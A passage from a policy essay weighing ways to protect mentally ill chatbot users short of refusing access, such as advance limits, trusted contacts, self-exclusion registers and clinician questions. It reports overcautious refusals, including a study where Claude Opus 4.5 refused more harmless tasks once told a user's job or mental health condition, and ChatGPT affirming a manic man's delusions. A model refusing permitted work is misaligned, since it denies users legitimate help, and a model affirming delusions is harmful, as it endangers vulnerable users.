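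Most people whom age prediction flags by mistake lose some features rather than their whole account, which supports offering a restricted version instead of refusing access. But a restricted version isn't necessarily safer. Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT the same mental health prompts on teen accounts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. On the 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and on the psychosis prompts it fell from 64% to 32%. More replies urged the user to involve a trusted adult (94%, up from 87%). The model may have changed between the two tests for other reasons. Still, a company that moved vulnerable adults to a restricted version would need to test how that version handled a crisis as well as what it blocked.

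Only part of the appeals process for age checks would suit psychiatric screening. OpenAI tells users that it has changed their settings, leaves the account working while they appeal, and has an outside company handle the sensitive images. Each of these measures would be at least as important for a psychiatric flag. The Discord breach shows the risk of requiring evidence for appeals, and a stolen letter about a person's psychosis could do more lasting damage than a stolen driver's license. Such a letter would also prove little, so the company would do better to let people appeal without medical records, for instance by explaining to a human reviewer that the alarming message came from a novel they are writing.

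The results from the UK and Australia apply most directly to users who move to another service. People there got around checks required by national law, on platforms that would be hard to replace because their friends used them. Someone refused by a chatbot company could switch much more easily, since a competitor's general assistant does the same job and their friends don't need to switch too. Pornography sites without age checks also drew visitors away from those that complied. If only some chatbot companies screened for psychiatric risk, the others would have a commercial reason not to.

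## Measures short of refusing access

If a company turns nobody away, its users have less reason to lie on a form or switch to a competitor. Several designs are meant to protect vulnerable people without refusing anyone access. They differ mainly in whether the user, a clinician or the company's software identifies who needs protection.

### Asking users and adapting the chatbot

A chatbot's settings could include a few optional questions about mental health. Someone with bipolar disorder might report past manic episodes, and the company would then instruct the chatbot to question that user's grand plans and ask about sleep. No one would lose access for answering honestly, though the company would still hold health data.

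Giving models information about users protects people only if the models use it well. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. An AI judge rated each answer's safety for a particular fictional person on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers scored about 3 for the most vulnerable people, who had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Including up to five facts about the person in the question raised the score to almost 4, still short of "moderately safe" on the researchers' scale. No experts checked the judge's ratings.

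The facts people said they would be most likely to share were nearly the same as those professionals considered most relevant. That is encouraging for a voluntary system, although people may be less willing to mention a psychotic episode than their income. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in eight models that interpret images. Their responses were safer on all five measures when the models were given the user's background, but even the strongest models rarely earned the top score.

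In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate Reddit users who often posted about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices, and ran long conversations between these simulated users and three chatbots. A classifier scored how much each message resembled delusional language, and the scores rose as the conversations went on. When the researchers gave the chatbot the user's latest score before each reply, the scores fell almost as steeply as they had risen.

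The classifier supplied both the warning and the measure of success, but two people who labeled 100 of the conversations mostly agreed with it about the direction of change. A bigger doubt is that a simulated user may abandon a belief much more easily than a deluded person would. Some of the Reddit forums were about daydreaming or feelings of unreality, not delusions. Because the score came from the user's messages, the experiment supports continuous detection more directly than it supports asking people questions.

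Models may also need instructions on how to use the information. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested six models in 4,200 generated conversations. The models recognized distress equally well whether or not the user was deluded, but differed in whether they acted on it. They confirmed fewer delusions when they had to assess the user's state with delusions in mind and had explicit guidance on how to respond.

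Models already adjust to what users say in conversation. *Please Reach Out* (2026) found that most models were more likely to suggest professional help as users disclosed more severe symptoms, but that referral rates also changed when the disclosure came in a hypothetical question or creative writing. An answer saved in the settings would not depend on how the user phrased each message.

Personal information can also backfire. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that stored details about users can make models more willing to go along with harmful requests, especially from emotionally dependent users. Other models become too cautious. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents harmful tasks and harmless versions of the same tasks, sometimes with a short description of the user. Adding the sentence "I have a mental health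 condition" slightly reduced how much of the harmful tasks most models completed. But it also led some to refuse more of the harmless ones:

| What Claude Opus 4.5 knew about the user | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8% |
| Job and hobbies | 38.1% |
| Job, hobbies and a mental health condition | 46.0% |

More than half of the increase came from the job and hobbies alone. The harmless tasks resembled harmful ones, so refusals would probably be rarer in everyday use. None of the tasks involved emotional conversation. Still, the chatbot might refuse ordinary work for a user who had answered honestly, and the user might not know why.

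A misplaced refusal can hurt people who use chatbots for support. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a woman who was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer felt insulted when ChatGPT said it couldn't break curses for her. She wanted chatbots to ask what people mean before refusing.

A company could avoid some of these problems by asking users how they want the chatbot to behave, not what illness they have. Anyone could choose "challenge me when I think I've made a great discovery" without disclosing a diagnosis. But people who see nothing wrong with themselves would have no reason to choose it.

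### Limits people set in advance

Someone who is becoming manic is unlikely to choose protective settings, but the same person may know between episodes what tends to go wrong. Psychiatric patients can already write statements about the treatment they would want in a crisis. While well, they could similarly ask a chatbot company to cap their daily use, block sessions after midnight or keep the chatbot from discussing their medication. The limits would have to be hard to remove during an episode. For example, a request to lift them could take effect only after three days.

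A clinician could help draw up these limits as part of a digital safety plan. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends exploring plans that restrict chatbot access during acute psychotic illness. It describes a man in his thirties who had slept about five hours in six nights after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. ChatGPT affirmed his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening, and he cited its advice when he turned down antipsychotic medication. Doctors detained him under mental health law, and his care plan included "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks in the hospital, his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas receded.

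The case can't show that the restriction helped, because the patient was also taking medication, receiving therapy and no longer using drugs. His doctors consider the drugs a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot. They acknowledge that the restriction limited his right to receive information, but defend it as temporary, targeted and subject to regular review.

He did not set the limit in advance either. It began when he lacked the capacity to decide, and he agreed to keep it after he went home. He had no psychiatric history, so he would have had no reason to write a plan beforehand. The same is true of most people in a first episode, who made up 17 of the 28 patients harmed at Vanderbilt. But his case suggests that a recovering patient may accept such a limit, which could then become an instruction for any later episode.

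A family can enforce a limit more easily than a company can, because relatives can keep a person's laptop from them, while a company can block only the accounts it knows about. But if a company applies a limit the user asked for at all times, it doesn't have to detect when to turn the limit on or know why the user wanted it.

### A named contact

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, launched in May 2026, also depends on a choice the user makes in advance. It is optional, unlike the emergency contact that China requires, and does not affect access to ChatGPT.

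OpenAI alerts a user's trusted contact only after monitoring software has flagged talk of suicide, ChatGPT has warned the user, and human reviewers have agreed that the concern is serious. If the user gets no warning, no reviewer sees the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. The message explains that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe and that the system may have misjudged how the user feels. Each user can have only one contact, and the feature doesn't cover work or school accounts.

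NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes journalists' attempts to find the feature in September. The reporter, an editor and several other users had never received an alert about it. A producer who was new to ChatGPT saw no mention of it when she set up an account on her phone. When she asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot suggested that she might be thinking of another app, then corrected itself. OpenAI said that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to users who type messages showing suicidal thoughts and serious distress. A spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

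A crisis is a poor time to ask users to choose a contact. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought a very upset person might find them harder to follow. In focus groups she and her colleagues held, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about such thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, because suicidal people often believe they are a burden to others.

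OpenAI could address much of this by offering the feature to everyone at sign-up, without asking about their mental health. Adoption figures would still not show whether contacts check in or whether checking in helps. A false alarm could frighten a friend and embarrass the user, though the human review should make false alarms less common. The feature also does nothing for someone who is deluded or manic but never mentions suicide.

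### Self-exclusion and checks triggered by behavior

British gamblers can ban themselves from every licensed gambling site at once by registering with a free service called GAMSTOP. They choose a term of six months, one year or five years, and can't cancel early. Since 2020, every online operator licensed in Great Britain has had to refuse anyone whose details match the register. Unlicensed foreign sites don't take part, and some advertise that fact.

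Sally Gainsbury's 2014 review of self-exclusion from gambling venues found that participants generally gambled less and felt better. But many continued to gamble in some form, and few people who might have benefited signed up. Those who do sign up already want to stop, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the ban.

A self-exclusion register like GAMSTOP would be harder to run for chatbots. Gambling sites have to verify who their customers are, while many chatbots require only an email address. Most people would also find general assistants harder to give up than gambling, so a register would make more sense for companion apps. It would list people who fear they are becoming dependent on these apps, so its operator would have to guard it closely.

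Britain's Gambling Commission also requires checks that customers don't ask for. Since February 2025, online operators have had to check for financial vulnerability when a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days. Operators search public records for signs such as bankruptcy or court judgments over unpaid debts. Finding one doesn't automatically bar the customer from gambling.

A chatbot company could do something similar with hours of use instead of deposits. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that platforms detect unusually intense use and respond by suggesting that the user take a break or get some sleep. There is no public record of who is mentally ill, so the company could check further only by asking users questions, such as how much they have slept this week.

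Giving a screening questionnaire only to heavy users would make its flags much more reliable. Suppose a questionnaire for psychosis and mania had a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. If 0.07% of all users were ill and everyone answered it, about 0.4% of its flags would be right. If only people who had chatted through several nights in a row answered it, and 5% of them were ill, about 23% would be right. The 85% and the 5% are invented, but a company could measure the real figures with the help of consenting users and clinicians.

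The questions would also come when the person might be ill, rather than months earlier. A novelist working through the night would spend only a minute answering them. But someone in a manic episode might still report feeling wonderful, and people who become ill without using the chatbot heavily would never see the questions.

### Questions from clinicians

Doctors and therapists could instead ask their patients about chatbots. Saba and Weeks (2026) argue for this in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry*. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), Saba suggests that clinicians mention that many people use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then ask whether the patient has tried it. They can also ask what helped and what caused problems, and offer to explain the risks, including those to privacy.

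Saba warns that patients who feel judged won't want to work with the clinician. Some clinicians may find it hard to keep a neutral tone. Newton (2026) reports in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* that seven in ten of the 197 practitioners in a British Psychological Society poll were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental health support.

Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) provide a longer interview guide in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*. It covers how patients use AI and why, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their beliefs or safety, and what it does to their daily lives. They based the guide on existing research, have not yet validated it, and stress that it is not a screening tool. Olisaeloka and colleagues also suggest that clinicians ask whether heavy use coincides with sleeplessness, intoxication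 or stress, and consider reading parts of the chats with the patient.

These questions might have helped the Danish man who told hospital staff that he used ChatGPT, since nobody followed it up. They might also have given Sophie Rottenberg a chance to tell her therapist what she had told the chatbot, though she could equally have hidden it by saying she used the chatbot for recipes.

Having clinicians ask the questions avoids most of the objections to screening by companies. The answers stay in medical records, someone trained can follow up on them, and an unnecessary question takes a few minutes of an appointment. But this can't reach people who don't see a clinician, including many who turn to a chatbot because they don't see one.

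### Screening only for companion and therapy products

A regulator could require screening questions only for products that people choose for emotional reasons. Hudon and colleagues distinguish general assistants, companion chatbots such as Replika, and chatbots built for mental health, such as Woebot and Wysa. They warn that findings about one type may not hold for another. Evidence that Woebot eases depression, for example, doesn't show that ChatGPT does.

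Someone who opens a therapy app probably expects questions about mood, and the app can use the answers to choose suitable exercises or refer the person to a clinician. A questionnaire's flags would also be correct more often. If 40% of a therapy app's users were depressed, about 79% of the people flagged by the PHQ-9 would be depressed, compared with 33% in the earlier example of a general chatbot. A positive result would be a poor reason to refuse access, since the app exists for people with depression, and would be more useful for finding those who need more help than an app can offer.

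Screening questions for companion apps would have to cover psychosis, mania and dependence as well as depression. Someone wrongly flagged as at risk might have to wait for companionship or be denied it, but they would keep the tools they use for work and study.

The main weakness of screening only companion and therapy products is that people also use general assistants for similar purposes. The survey Gawel describes found that many users of generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health, and many of the best-known cases of AI-associated delusions involve ChatGPT. Such screening would miss those users and might push others toward a general assistant that doesn't screen.

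### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Who decides | Data needed | Who is missed | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional questions that change the chatbot | The user | What the user chooses to report | People who don't answer or don't know they are ill | An overcautious chatbot that may refuse harmless tasks |
| Limits set in advance | The user while well, perhaps with a clinician | The limits, but not necessarily the reason | People in a first episode, or who open another account | A limit that gets in the way when the user is well |
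| Named contact | The user picks the contact; software and reviewers decide when to notify them | Conversations and the contact's details | People with no contact, or who never mention suicide | A frightened friend and an embarrassed user |
| Self-exclusion | The user | Enough detail to recognize the person elsewhere | People who don't want to stop, or who use services outside the scheme | A ban that the user regrets but can't end early |
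| Checks triggered by behavior | The company's software | Hours and times of use, and perhaps a few answers | People who become ill without heavy use, or who deny symptoms | An unwanted reminder or question |
| Questions from clinicians | The clinician and the patient | What the patient says | People who see no clinician | A few minutes of an appointment |
| Screening by product type | The company, under rules set by a regulator | Questionnaire answers | People harmed by general assistants | Delay or loss of a companion or therapy app |

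A company could combine several of these measures and still miss someone like the Danish man, who became manic over eight weeks. He had no psychiatric history to report and no obvious reason to set limits or exclude himself, and he was using a general assistant. Trusted Contact would have done nothing unless he had talked about suicide, and a clinician would probably have asked about his chatbot use only once he was in the hospital. A check on long sessions might have helped him sooner, but only if he could see something was wrong.
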